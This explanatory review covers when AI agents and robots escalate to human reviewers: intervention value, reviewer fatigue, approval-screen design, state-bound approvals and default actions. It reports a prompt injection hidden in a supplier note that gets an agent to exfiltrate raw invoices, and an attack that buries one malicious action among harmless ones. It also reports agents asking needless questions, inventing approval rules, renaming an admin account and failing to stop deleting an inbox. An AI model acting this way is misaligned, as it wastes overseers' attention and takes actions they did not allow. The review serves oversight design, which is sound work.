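Anyone who designs a software agent has to decide which of its decisions should wait for a person. The usual rule is to escalate when the estimated risk of failure exceeds a threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold from two costs, the labour of the person who answers and the damage if the agent acts on a wrong decision:

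ask if the agent's chance of being right < 1 − (cost of labour / cost of an error)

If an error is four times as bad as taking up the person's time, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75 percent likely to be right.

Researchers tested eight language models on decisions such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and told the models how accurate their information was. From the replies, they estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold was about 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same company. Llama 3.3 70B would have escalated more than half the time even with perfect information. A company that hasn't measured its model's threshold therefore can't tell whether the agent will ask too often or too rarely. Training one model to work through the costs step by step made its decisions almost perfect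 when it received an accuracy figure, but its score fell to about 84 percent without one.

### Why the risk of failure is not enough

The threshold rule assumes that the person's answer is always right and that asking has no downside except the person's labour. It also depends only on how the agent would do by itself. An agent that has overwritten the only copy of a file is very likely to fail at its task, but a person can't bring the file back, so asking wastes their time. The delivery robot on the kerb is almost certain not to get across by itself, so it would ask under any risk threshold. But it is safe where it is, and a wrong "Yes" can put it in front of a car.

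More accurate predictions of failure don't solve this. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a program to predict whether an agent's run would fail. Given one failing and one successful run, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94 percent of the time. When the program predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or showed the agent a warning. On a set of factual questions, these interventions cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64 percent to 38.5 percent or lower.

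The interventions rescued some failing runs but derailed others that would have succeeded. The net effect depends on both:

change in success rate = (failure rate × share of failing runs rescued) − (success rate × share of good runs disrupted)

When an intervention disrupts a run, the failure passes the first test for a joint error, because the agent would have succeeded alone. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, an agent working alone failed 89 percent of the time. Interventions rescued about 12 percent of its failing runs and disrupted about 56 percent of its successful ones, for a net gain of 4.5 percentage points in its success rate. At the same rates, interventions would disrupt more runs than they rescued for any agent that failed less than 82 percent of the time.

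*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) similarly argues that the usefulness of an alarm about a coding agent depends on the action it triggers. Retrying may fix a run that failed by chance, but it probably won't help if the problem is too hard for the model.

### A rule based on intervention value

A better rule is to ask when the expected outcome with a person's help beats the expected outcome without it. The difference is the intervention value:

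intervention value = expected outcome if the agent asks − best expected outcome if it does not

The agent should ask when this is above zero. The calculation has to include the assistant's errors and the cost of delay.

| Term | What it includes | Delivery robot on the kerb |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome without asking | The best the machine can do alone, whether it continues, waits or gives up | It waits for the plastic to blow away and arrives late |
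| Benefit of a right answer | How much better things go, times how likely a right answer is | It crosses straight away |
| Harm of a wrong answer | How much worse things go, times how likely that is, including answers that are out of date or that the machine misapplies | It rolls in front of a car |
| Cost of delay | Whatever happens while the machine waits for a reply | Almost nothing |
| Cost of attention | The person's time, and any loss of care over other requests | A few seconds of work |

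Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, adds some of these terms to the threshold rule. If we leave out the cost of the work the agent still has to do, the formula is:

ask if the agent's chance of being right < the helper's chance of being right − (cost of asking / cost of an error)

Suppose asking for help, including the delay, does 5 percent as much harm as an error. If the helper is always right, the agent should ask when it is less than 95 percent likely to be right, which is the usual rule. If the helper is right 60 percent of the time, the agent should ask only when it is less than 55 percent likely to be right. Shaikh assumes that the helper is equally reliable in every situation and that an error does the same harm whoever makes it.

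The second assumption fails for a machine that has already stopped safely. Suppose that waiting alone costs the robot's owner an average of $2 in late deliveries. Asking costs $0.20 of the assistant's time and usually gets the robot moving at once. A collision costs $20,000. Asking then saves $1.80 each time, minus the expected cost of collisions, so it pays only if

chance that the reply causes a collision < $1.80 / $20,000, or about 1 in 11,000

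Even if 99.9 percent of an assistant's replies were safe, one collision per thousand requests would cost an average of $20 per request, ten times as much as waiting.

The calculation is different for a car stopped in a traffic lane. If each wait carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $20,000 collision from behind, waiting costs an average of $20. Asking would remain worthwhile until the assistant's replies caused collisions about 11 times as often as the robot's own decisions. Whether asking is worthwhile can also change from day to day. During the San Francisco power cut, a confirmation request that caused little delay on an ordinary day put cars in a long queue, so the harm from delay rose sharply while the benefit of the answer stayed the same.

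### Measuring intervention value by replaying runs

Intervention value is hard to measure because a log records only what happened. If the agent asked for help, nobody knows how it would have done alone. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, got round this by using simulated tasks that they could replay:

1. They let an agent work on a task and picked a point partway through.
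2. They replayed its recorded actions to recreate the situation at that point, and checked that it matched the original run.
3. From there they tried each option separately. The agent continued alone, a helper stepped in, or the run ended.
4. They scored each result. In the household tasks, success earned 1 point, failure −1 and quitting 0, with small deductions for using the helper and for each step.

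They then trained controllers, programs that choose among the options using only what is known at that point. They measured each controller by its regret, the gap between the best option's score and the score of the option it chose.

The main test used ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent explores through text commands. The helper was an expert program that took over the task. A controller trained to predict whether the agent would fail had an average regret of 0.51. Training it to predict in more detail how well the agent would do alone lowered regret only to 0.45. Training it to predict how well things would go if the expert took over, with nothing else changed, lowered regret to 0.09, so the controllers had mostly lacked information about the helper.

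A risk score can't provide that information. Among situations where the predicted risk of failure was above 70 percent, calling the expert was best in 46 percent and quitting was best in 48 percent. Both kinds of situation occurred at every level of risk, so no threshold could separate them. Better calibration didn't help either. A score is well calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the runs it rates at 70 percent risk do fail. In one comparison, almost eliminating the calibration error of the agent's confidence score left regret exactly the same.

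The gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems. Regret fell from 0.42 to 0.39 on school mathematics and from 0.44 to 0.42 on questions that require combining facts, and the second difference could easily be due to chance. In these tests, the helper was the same model working out its answer again. When the researchers replaced its help with the correct answer, the gain in mathematics rose from about 0.03 to 0.13, so the weak helper had probably limited the gain there. The gain on the factual questions hardly changed, which suggests that the risk score already contained most of the information the controller needed. Predicting intervention value is therefore most useful when the helper is good at rescuing some risky runs but not others.

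A live test on 300 new household tasks used a stronger AI model, GPT-5.4, as the helper.

| When the agent handed over | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 24% |
| When predicted risk was high | 48% | 37% |
| When the controller trained on outcomes chose to | 35% | 45% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |

Handing every task to GPT-5.4 did worse than handing over about a third of them, presumably because the original agent could complete some tasks that GPT-5.4 failed.

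This is good evidence for the principle, but the helper was always an expert program. It finished the whole task whenever it could, which remote human assistants rarely do. When the researchers made it stop after two or three steps, which is closer to giving advice, a controller beat the one trained on failure only if it predicted the outcomes both with and without help.

### When the helper is a person

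The best evidence about human helpers comes from customer service. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in August 2024. Alibaba gave 302 workers an AI agent that handled simple chats under their supervision, while another 345 workers handled every chat themselves. The table compares chats that a worker took over from the agent with similar chats that a worker handled from the start.

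| Why the worker took over | Length of chat | Rating out of 5 | Customers returning with the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem the agent couldn't solve | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| The worker chose to step in | 10% longer | 0.5 lower | 3 points fewer, on weak evidence |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 41% longer | 0.9 lower | 6 points more |

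When workers took over from the agent after a customer had become frustrated, they replied more slowly, wrote less and suggested fewer solutions. The software usually detected frustration late in the chat, and the researchers think that by then the workers saw little chance of putting things right. If so, a request for help can lose much of its value within a few minutes even when the risk of failure keeps rising.

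The comparison doesn't measure intervention value, because it sets late takeovers against human service throughout rather than against what would have happened if the agent had carried on. Chats that the agent finished alone also had ratings 0.9 lower, and taking over may still have been the better choice. Some of the frustrated customers might also have been hard to please whoever served them.

### How tired reviewers change the calculation

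A request can also make a person less careful with the requests that follow. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests, called the capacity. After that, the catch rate falls by 2 percentage points with each request until it reaches 20 percent. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, but only one in five after 65 requests.

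Turan applied the model to 125 actions proposed by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge. Software rated the risk of each action, and Turan varied how many went to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through if the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
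| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety peaked below full escalation in all three cases. But the reviewers were simulated, and Turan acknowledges that the peak follows from the model's assumption about how they tire. The simulation doesn't show whether real people tire that way.

The same model suggests that an attacker could exploit a reviewer's tiredness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the software escalated 88 percent of routine actions, 50 harmless ones were enough to get the malicious action approved 40 percent of the time. When it escalated 26 percent, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

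An invented example shows when asking less is safer. An agent proposes 100 actions, of which 10 are bad. Software ranks them by risk and sends the riskiest to a reviewer, who catches a share of the bad ones:

catch rate = 0.95 − 0.006 × number of requests

| Actions sent to the reviewer | Bad actions among them | Catch rate | Bad actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 20 | 8 | 83% | 6.6 |
| Riskiest 50 | 9.5 on average | 65% | 6.2 |
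| All 100 | 10 | 35% | 3.5 |

When the agent makes 50 requests instead of 20, the reviewer sees another 1.5 bad actions and catches about one of them. But the reviewer also becomes less careful and misses 1.4 more of the 8 bad actions in the original 20 requests. The extra requests therefore slightly reduce the total number of bad actions caught.

The result depends on how quickly the reviewer tires. The next table shows the number of bad actions caught at different rates.

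| Fall in catch rate per request | 20 requests | 50 requests | 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| 0.05 percentage points | 7.5 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 percentage points | 7.3 | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| 0.6 percentage points | 6.6 | 6.2 | 3.5 |

Of these three choices, asking about all 100 actions is best if the catch rate falls by less than about 0.09 points per request, asking about 50 is best if it falls by between about 0.09 and 0.45 points, and asking about 20 is best if it falls by more. Asking about fewer actions also depends on the software ranking them well. If it chose 20 at random, only 2 of them would be bad on average, and the reviewer would catch 1.7. Even a very tired reviewer who saw all 100 would catch more.

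Nobody seems to have measured how quickly people who review agents' actions become less accurate, but there are signs that they become less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people reviewing code written by AI agents, and found that they approved more of it over time while writing 28 percent fewer comments. This could partly be justified trust, although the paper argues that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviewing permission requests because they were tired, short of time or given too much information. Neither paper gives a figure to put into the formula, but a company could get one by planting known bad actions among the requests and recording how many its reviewers caught as the day went on.

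### Questions with nothing to resolve

Some requests for help take up a person's attention without any benefit. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) gave five small language models unambiguous instructions, such as to send the draft addressed to Sam when there was only one such draft. They report that four of the models asked which item the user meant on 82 to 93 percent of these instructions, while the fifth, Phi-4, asked on about 36 percent.

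These figures don't measure how often agents in general ask needless questions. The task had only three items to choose from, and the researchers needed models that sometimes asked and sometimes acted. They screened 13 model families and kept five. Many of the rejected families either always asked or never did.

Four of the five models asked about clear requests even though their internal activity showed that they had correctly recognized the requests as clear, so improving their ability to detect ambiguity would probably not help. Adding an instruction to the prompt increased the simulated supervisor's workload. Adjusting a model's internal activity when it was about to ask about a clear request removed most of the workload while preserving questions about ambiguous requests.

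In terms of intervention value, a needless question has drawbacks and no benefit. It can cause a joint error if the person answers in a hurry and picks the wrong draft. Frequent questions also reduce the number of agents one person can supervise.

### How much review a reliability target needs

Companies often start from a different question, which is how much human review they need for an agent's work to be reliable enough. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a way to work this out and try it on 16 AI systems. The systems answered 750 questions about patients' hospital records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated its confidence, and the method sends answers below a chosen confidence level to a clinician:

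overall reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × reviewer's accuracy)

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate by themselves, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. To qualify for a target of 76 percent reliability, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2 percent of its answers, while Sonnet 5 needed review for only 29.6 percent. Both shares include a safety margin because the method requires strong statistical evidence that the system meets the target. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. By the formula, about 84 percent of the answers it didn't send for review were right, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.4.

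No clinician reviewed the answers in this test. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would get 90 percent of cases right, however many they saw and however hard the cases were. They also calculated the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would still meet the target, which was about 81 percent for GPT-5.4 and 68 percent for Sonnet 5. GPT-5.4 would give its reviewers more work and also depend more on their accuracy, which is a problem if they make more mistakes as they tire.

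The percentages are rough because some systems used only a few levels of confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five and could meet the target only by sending every answer for review. This is a practical reason to ask for finely graded confidence scores, which give the company more choices about how much to review.

### When to ask every time

The case for frequent approval is strongest when an action can't be undone. Turan's scoring gives allowing an action the agent should never take 50 times the penalty of an unnecessary request. Before human tiredness was taken into account, the policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost everything, because the software couldn't reliably identify which of the difficult actions were dangerous.

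Approval also has much less scope to cause a joint error when the agent would otherwise have acted than when it has stopped and needs permission to continue. If a reviewer wrongly approves a deletion that the agent was about to carry out, the result is the same as if the agent had not asked. But a wrong "Yes" to the robot on the kerb causes an accident that would not otherwise have happened. An approval step can still do harm by causing delay, leading to wrong refusals or making a company feel safe enough to remove other protections.

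*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides some evidence that asking for approval of every action can work when there are few actions. 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. Another set rules in advance for categories such as spending money, choosing whether the agent could act freely, had to ask or could never act. The rules cut the average number of requests to 10.9, but the group using them blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity.

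People who received fewer requests weren't more careful with them. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, 133 did so because a person approved them. Even the group that judged every action blocked only about 60 percent of the unwanted ones. The study was too short to show whether people would stay as careful after weeks of requests, and the conditions differed in more than the number of requests.

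An agent could ask for help before every irreversible action without asking often, since many agents seem to take few such actions. In one failed run from Wang and colleagues' study of long agent tasks, an agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else and then waited for 81 turns. Only two of its 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the message, changed anything outside its own workspace. A rule requiring approval for outside changes would have produced two requests, and either could have revealed the mistake.

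Such a rule works only if the software can recognise these actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that human review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A harmless-looking command can run a script that deletes files, so a filter that checks only the command may not flag it for review.

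Some agents take irreversible actions all day, such as sending emails to customers. A person who has to approve every email may soon start approving them without reading them. The company could use more reviewers, let the agent send fewer emails, or hold each email for a few minutes so that someone can still cancel it. If a mistake could do serious harm and the reviewers can't keep up, it is safer not to let the agent take that kind of action.

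## How to put the question and use the answer

Even when an agent asks for help at the right moment, it can cause a joint error if its question leaves out important information or its software misuses the reply. Designers have measures against both problems, but the evidence for them is uneven.

### Wording the question and showing the evidence

The delivery robot's question, "Proceed?", makes crossing seem like the normal thing to do, so the assistant only has to confirm it. A more neutral question would be about the facts the decision depends on, such as "Can you see the road clearly in both directions?" The assistant would then have had to say that she couldn't see to the left. But the question shouldn't be too open. In the traffic-video study, many untrained people who were asked to describe a scene were unsure what to say.

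Designers can also hide the agent's recommendation until the person has answered. This guards against people agreeing with the agent because it sounds sure, but it also deprives them of useful advice when the agent is right. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that an AI's explanations can make people rely on it too much unless those explanations make its conclusion easier to check.

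Their own experiment tested what a reviewer should see. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so a reviewer can't detect the problem from the request alone.

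Eighty volunteers each used one of four approval screens for 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action, with file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
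| The same facts, with related events linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more evidence. The last screen added a plain statement of the consequence, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the events behind it. People approved fewer unsafe requests with this screen than with the log, but after statistical adjustment the difference could have been anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

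Better evidence takes longer to read. At the median decision times, a reviewer could make about 220 decisions an hour with the short description but 108 with the last screen. Participants also rated both of the fuller screens as much more demanding, which could make reviewers tire sooner.

The statement on the last screen has to come from a record of what the agent did, because the agent's summary may repeat its mistake. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software detected 89 percent of 120 violations. If the software misses a violation, a tidy screen could falsely reassure the reviewer.

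### "I cannot tell" and a second answer

Participants in that experiment could only approve or deny. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares approval features across agents, reports the same limit in some products, including ChatGPT Actions and the default mode of the agent Manus. With only those two options, a reviewer who lacks the evidence to decide has to guess or refuse.

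An "I cannot tell" button lets reviewers answer honestly when they lack the information to decide. The system should treat that answer as withholding permission and try to supply what is missing, such as another camera view or the history of a file. The monitor built by Hossain and colleagues similarly distinguishes a violation from an unknown. In its strictest setting it blocks both, but a person who sees "unknown" knows to look for more evidence. Using the button takes time, and some reviewers may use it to avoid hard decisions.

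Where a mistake would be very serious, the system can require two people to approve separately. If each reviewer approved 24.2 percent of unsafe requests, as on the best screen, and their errors were independent, the share approved by both would be:

0.242 × 0.242 ≈ 0.06, or 6 percent

The same rule would reduce approval of legitimate requests from 85.8 percent to about 74 percent and double the work. The benefit would also be smaller in practice, because two people looking at the same incomplete screen are likely to make the same mistake. The second reviewer should not see the first answer and should preferably examine different evidence. The newcomers who noticed the wrong settings at Nogales and in the Seychelles had looked at the controls themselves.

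Hossain and colleagues didn't vary how neutral the wording was, offer an "I cannot tell" option or use second reviewers, so their experiment doesn't show how much these measures would help people who supervise software agents.

### Tying an approval to what the person saw

Even a careful answer to a good question can become wrong before it is used. Suppose a company keeps two copies of a database. Copy A serves customers and copy B is a spare.

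| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | An agent sees that B is a spare and asks to delete it to save money |
| 10:25 | A fails, and the system automatically makes B the live copy |
| 10:40 | A person reads the 10:00 request and approves it |

The answer age is 40 minutes. If the software simply carries out the approved command, it deletes the company's live database. This would be a joint error, because the agent would have left B alone if it had received no reply, and a person who could see the current state would have refused the command.

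To prevent it, the software can tie the approval to a recorded state. At 10:00 it stores the request, B's status as a spare, and the version number of the record containing that status, perhaps 17. The switch at 10:25 changes the record to version 18. When the approval arrives, the software reads the record again, finds that the version has changed and does not delete B. It then sends a new request that lists B as live.

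The software has to combine the check and the deletion into one operation that nothing can interrupt. Otherwise A could fail between the two. A gap of this kind contributed to a major internet outage in October 2025, described in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. DynamoDB is one of its database services. A program that updated DynamoDB's internet addresses first checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. Unusual delays then held it up while a second program applied a newer plan. The first program overwrote the newer plan with its old one, and the second program's clean-up deleted the old plan while it was in use. This removed all of DynamoDB's addresses in one AWS region. No person's approval was involved, so the same fault can occur with delays much shorter than 40 minutes.

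Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, produced the approval version of this fault with a coding agent. One session asked to change a file and waited for approval. Meanwhile, another session changed the same file. When the first session's approval came through, the software overwrote the newer work. The researchers then built 300 test cases, in 160 of which the file had changed since the approval. Software that ignored the file's version overwrote newer work in all 160. Software that checked the version blocked all 160 and carried out all 140 valid approvals.

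The tests counted any newer version as a conflict, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. In real use, many changes are harmless. If B's record changed every time it copied new data from A, an approval would be out of date within seconds. The designer has to record only the facts the decision depends on, such as whether B is a spare and whether A is healthy, and the system will not check any fact left out.

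An expiry time is simpler but cruder. A 30-minute limit would have saved the database in the example, but not if A had failed at 10:02 and the approval had come at 10:05. It would also reject the answer of someone who spent an hour investigating.

Expiry times are still useful where nothing has a version number, as on a street. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, set them according to how quickly the situation is changing:

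usable life of an approval ≈ distance from the safety limit / recent change per step

Dividing the margin left before a limit by the recent rate of change gives an estimate of how long an approval will stay valid. For example, if a network may lose at most 10 percent of its data packets, is losing 6 percent now, and has been changing by 1 point per step, an approval should stay valid for about 4 steps. In five simulated systems with no attacker, between 3.4 and 24.7 percent of approvals that were correct when given were wrong eight steps later. Using this estimate cut that range to between 0 and 1.8 percent. The estimate can't account for sudden changes, such as a child stepping into the road.

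*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that combines a recorded state and an expiry time with two further protections. Each approval works only once, so an agent that retries after a crash can't pay the same invoice twice. Before making a result permanent, the software also compares what the action did with what the person approved. If marking an invoice as paid also triggers an unapproved notification, the software undoes both changes. In tests with planted faults, it rejected the wrong result in all 39 combinations of task and fault. The comparison works best with databases that can hold changes back for inspection. Once an outside service has accepted a payment, the software can only record the problem and halt any dependent steps. Somebody also has to specify the permitted changes in advance, which the researchers did by hand for these tests.

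The evidence for state-bound approvals is stronger than for most other measures, but it concerns the software. People may become careless if the system often repeats questions they have already answered.

### When the person and the machine disagree

When the software refuses to carry out an approved action, it overrides the person who approved it. An asymmetric rule can settle which of them prevails. A person may always make the system more cautious, but a reply that makes it less cautious must pass the system's own checks. For example, the system obeys "stop" or "don't delete that" at once, but acts on "go" or "delete it" only if the action passes its checks.

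*Right to History* (2026) proposes a control layer for agents in which an action doesn't happen if the person rejects it. If they approve it, the software runs the full set of checks again, including whether the agent still has the necessary permissions, so the approval removes only the need to ask. Under this rule, the delivery robot could have ignored the plastic sheet after the "Yes", but not the moving object that the side sensor had detected.

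Letting a system veto a person's decisions could weaken human authority. Systems often request human help because they have failed to assess a situation correctly, and a system that can overrule the person may repeat its mistake. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stop them and to override or reverse their output.

Refusing to proceed is different from refusing to stop. If an agent won't delete a database, an administrator can still delete it by hand or change the rule that blocked it. If an agent won't stop deleting, as happened with Summer Yue's inbox, the damage grows while the person looks for another way to stop it.

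This is a good reply only if the person has another way to act. The police officer in Austin could switch off the stuck robotaxi's automated system and drive the car, but a remote assistant who can only give advice cannot. The rule therefore needs an override for somebody with the authority to take over the task, and the system should show them which check failed. The override should take more effort than an ordinary "Yes", or people will use it routinely.

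It can also be unclear which reply is more cautious. Stopping a car on a railway crossing is more dangerous than letting it roll off, and stopping a database migration halfway can be riskier than letting it continue. In such cases, "stop" should mean continuing only to the nearest safe stopping point.

A second reviewer would help more than the system's checks in a case like the Austin school bus, where the software may have had little evidence of its own. Accidents like these are the main evidence for the asymmetric rule, and its effect on joint errors in software agents appears to be untested. A test would have to count both the good and the bad instructions that the checks blocked.

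### Matching states and briefing whoever takes over

Software agents need a check like the lever interlock that engineers proposed after the Nogales crash. Before control passes between a person and an agent, the software can compare the files, rules and pending commands each side is using, and pause the transfer if they differ. In Grigorev's case, a comparison would have shown that the old state file listed a live course platform missing from the current one. Such checks slow the transfer, and the main evidence for them comes from drones.

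Approvals should not pass automatically from one agent to another. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) includes a test in which one agent loses its permission and a second takes over its work. The software must refuse the second agent's actions until that agent receives its own permission, but any commitment the first agent made must remain visible. For example, an agent that takes over a booking should know what its predecessor promised the customer.

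The person or system taking control also needs to be told what has changed, which rules apply and which steps are unfinished. For example, a coding agent may not know that its user edited a command before approving it. Software can compile the list of changes from saved files, which is more reliable than asking either side to remember.

Agents' own summaries can mislead their readers. Yue's agent apparently lost a restriction this way, but *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found that summaries can also add restrictions that never existed. Some agents given the vague instruction "Some actions need approval" wrote handover notes stating that a particular action needed approval when no rule required it. The researchers replaced the vague instruction with a precise one, which limited approval to actions that needed it under the rules or the user's request. In 76 of 1,862 matched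 pairs of summaries, only the summary written under the vague instruction contained an invented restriction, while in 14 pairs only the one written under the precise instruction did.

The precise sentence also reduced needless requests for approval from 278 to 112 over 1,920 runs, while agents asked about as often when approval was necessary. An invented restriction is usually less dangerous than a lost one, but it takes up a reviewer's attention. The safest briefing copies the rules word for word and summarises only the rest.

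### If nobody answers

A system that asks for help also needs a plan for when no reply comes. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* requires an agent that waits for evidence to have a condition for resuming, a deadline and a plan for when the deadline passes. *Right to History* treats silence until the deadline as a rejection. For the spare database, this means keeping B, which takes up some storage.

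*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the opposite default for medium-risk actions, where the agent notifies the user and goes ahead unless they cancel within, for example, 30 seconds. This avoids many interruptions, but 30 seconds is very short. In the approval-screen experiment, at least half of the decisions made with full evidence took 33 seconds or more, and those participants were already looking at the screen. Proceeding after silence is therefore best kept for actions that are easy to undo, such as saving an email as a draft.

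For vehicles, the usual default is to stop, but a robot that can wait safely on the kerb can't do so halfway across a road. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which stopping caused trouble. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over where they partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2025, a food delivery robot paused while crossing a road and held up a fire engine.

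Shraga and colleagues likewise warn that doing nothing isn't necessarily safe for software that keeps a changing system running. The default has to depend on the situation, as in these examples.

| Situation when no reply comes | Reasonable default |
|---|---|
| An agent wants to delete a spare database | Keep it and ask again |
| A robot is waiting on the kerb | Stay there |
| A robot is already in the road | Leave by the clearest route that its own sensors can check |
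| An agent is partway through moving live data | Finish or reverse the current step, then pause |
| A server is failing and customers are losing data | Take a limited emergency step that somebody approved in advance |

It also helps to ask earlier. A robot that asks before it leaves the kerb, or an agent that asks before it starts moving the data, can wait safely for an answer. But the person then has to decide with less information about what will happen later.

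### What platforms and standards offer

Agent platforms already provide some of these measures. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes three common arrangements: approval before an action, review after it, and a pause when a warning sign appears. According to the survey in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Claude Code shows people proposed file changes for approval, while the coding agent Devin presents its plan for review first and the finished code later. Approving a plan means fewer interruptions, but the person can't judge steps the agent hasn't worked out yet.

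AWS offers two features that are easy to confuse. With user confirmation, the agent pauses before a particular action and the user answers yes or no (AWS, *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*). With return of control, the agent passes the proposed action to the developer's own application, which determines what happens next (AWS, *Return control to the agent developer*).

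AWS illustrates confirmation and return of control with an agent that helps employees request time off. With confirmation, an employee might see the proposed dates and press "Yes". With return of control, the application could first check how many days the employee has left, let them change the dates, or reject the request. Return of control doesn't necessarily put a person in charge, because the application may decide by itself. Its advantage is that the developer can have the application check the current state immediately before the action. But the developer has to write that check, and a carelessly written application could protect the user less than a simple confirmation would.

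The international consensus on AI safety reached in Singapore in 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes guidance on managing agents. It recommends matching human approval requirements to the risk and reversibility of each action, and relaxing them as an agent proves reliable. It also recommends that agents be unable to tamper with the mechanisms that stop them, and that reviewers see a summary of the plan and a record of the tools the agent used. These recommendations fit the evidence on approval screens and the half of the asymmetric rule that guarantees a person can always stop the system. The guidance states that the evidence behind its principles varies considerably.

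According to Brettin and colleagues, SAE International's *J3016* doesn't address what should happen if the connection fails while a person is remotely helping a vehicle outside the conditions it was designed for. The standard mentions stopping in the lane as one response but treats the matter as outside its scope. They also report that the British standard BSI Flex 1886 leaves reliance on the connection as an open research question.

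Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote help only where a separate onboard system could bring the vehicle to an acceptable stop without the connection. The vehicle would then have a tested fallback if it got no reply. But the rule could exclude remote help at some roadworks and other difficult places, where companies most want to use it.
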